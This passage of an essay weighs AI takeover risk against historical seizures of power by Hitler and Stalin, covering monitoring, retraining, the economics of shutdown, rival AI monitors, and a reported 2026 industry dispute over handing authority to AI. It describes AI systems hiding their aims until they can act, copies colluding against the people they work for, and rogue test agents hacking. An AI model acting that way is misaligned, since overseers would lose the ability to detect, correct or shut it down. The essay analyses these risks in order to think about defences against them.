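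But suspicion isn't always enough. Bavarian officials knew Hitler was dangerous and still let him go. People can also distrust AI in general while trusting the assistant they use every day. And surveillance doesn't prevent every incident. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) lists hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July among that year's cyberattacks.

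Developers also have powers over an AI that no government had over an upstart. They can examine its internal workings, retrain it to behave differently and test it in thousands of invented situations, whereas nobody could test how Stalin would behave as General Secretary before he got the job.

The reply is that these methods are imperfect, and that retraining removes only the faults developers notice. The Forethought report notes that researchers have already built AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. It describes the deceptions of its time as basic and easy to discover, but predicts that more capable systems will be harder to check. Detection methods will improve too, so the danger depends on whether they improve faster than AI systems' ability to deceive.

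A developer can also shut an AI down, but may be as unwilling to do so as Hindenburg was to dismiss Hitler. With revenue of 40 billion dollars a year, OpenAI would lose about 3.3 billion by shutting down its AI for a month. If a disaster would cost the company 100 billion dollars and the whole world a trillion, a company that considered only its own losses would accept the shutdown only if it expected the chance of disaster to fall by more than 3.3 percentage points. For the world as a whole, a reduction of 0.33 points would be enough. If the reduction were between 0.33 and 3.3 points, the company would keep the AI running even though the public would be better off if it were shut down.

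Incumbents will also have their own AI systems. Grace argues that we should compare an advanced AI with people who have the latest AI tools, not with people who have none. Rival systems could look for suspicious behaviour and alert everyone to an AI's first failed attempt.

This defence works best if the systems fail for different reasons. If three systems each detect 70 percent of plots, only 2.7 percent of plots escape all three when their failures are independent, but 30 percent escape when they all miss the same plots. Copies of the same AI might also cooperate against the people they work for, although coordinating in secret is difficult. The Forethought report adds that outside checks would be weaker if one developer had much more capable AI than everyone else.

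### The dispute of November 2026

All these safeguards depend on people wanting to keep control. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether some of them intended to give it up.

The argument became public through Madison Mills's Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions said that some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI is clearly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, more people will die if humans stay in charge. Mills quoted a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even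 if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

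Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). But he had mixed views on letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

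Nobody in this exchange publicly defended government by AI, but some people in the industry expect it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes this outcome and calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson, he said that people share the expectation because they think government by AI is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Someone at a large AI lab told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option after superintelligence (Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

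Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Stalin's job as General Secretary looked like a set of tasks, such as filing documents and assigning staff. The danger depends more on whether people could take a task back than on how important it is. A city can ban self-driving cars if they prove dangerous, but taking back control of weapons, or of the systems that check other AI systems, is much harder.

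Amodei accepts that it may be necessary to limit how autonomously AI is used to build more capable AI. According to Mills, Amodei told CBS in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. Schleicher's camp made a similar calculation in January 1933, when it offered Hitler the army's support because it feared that Papen would return to power.
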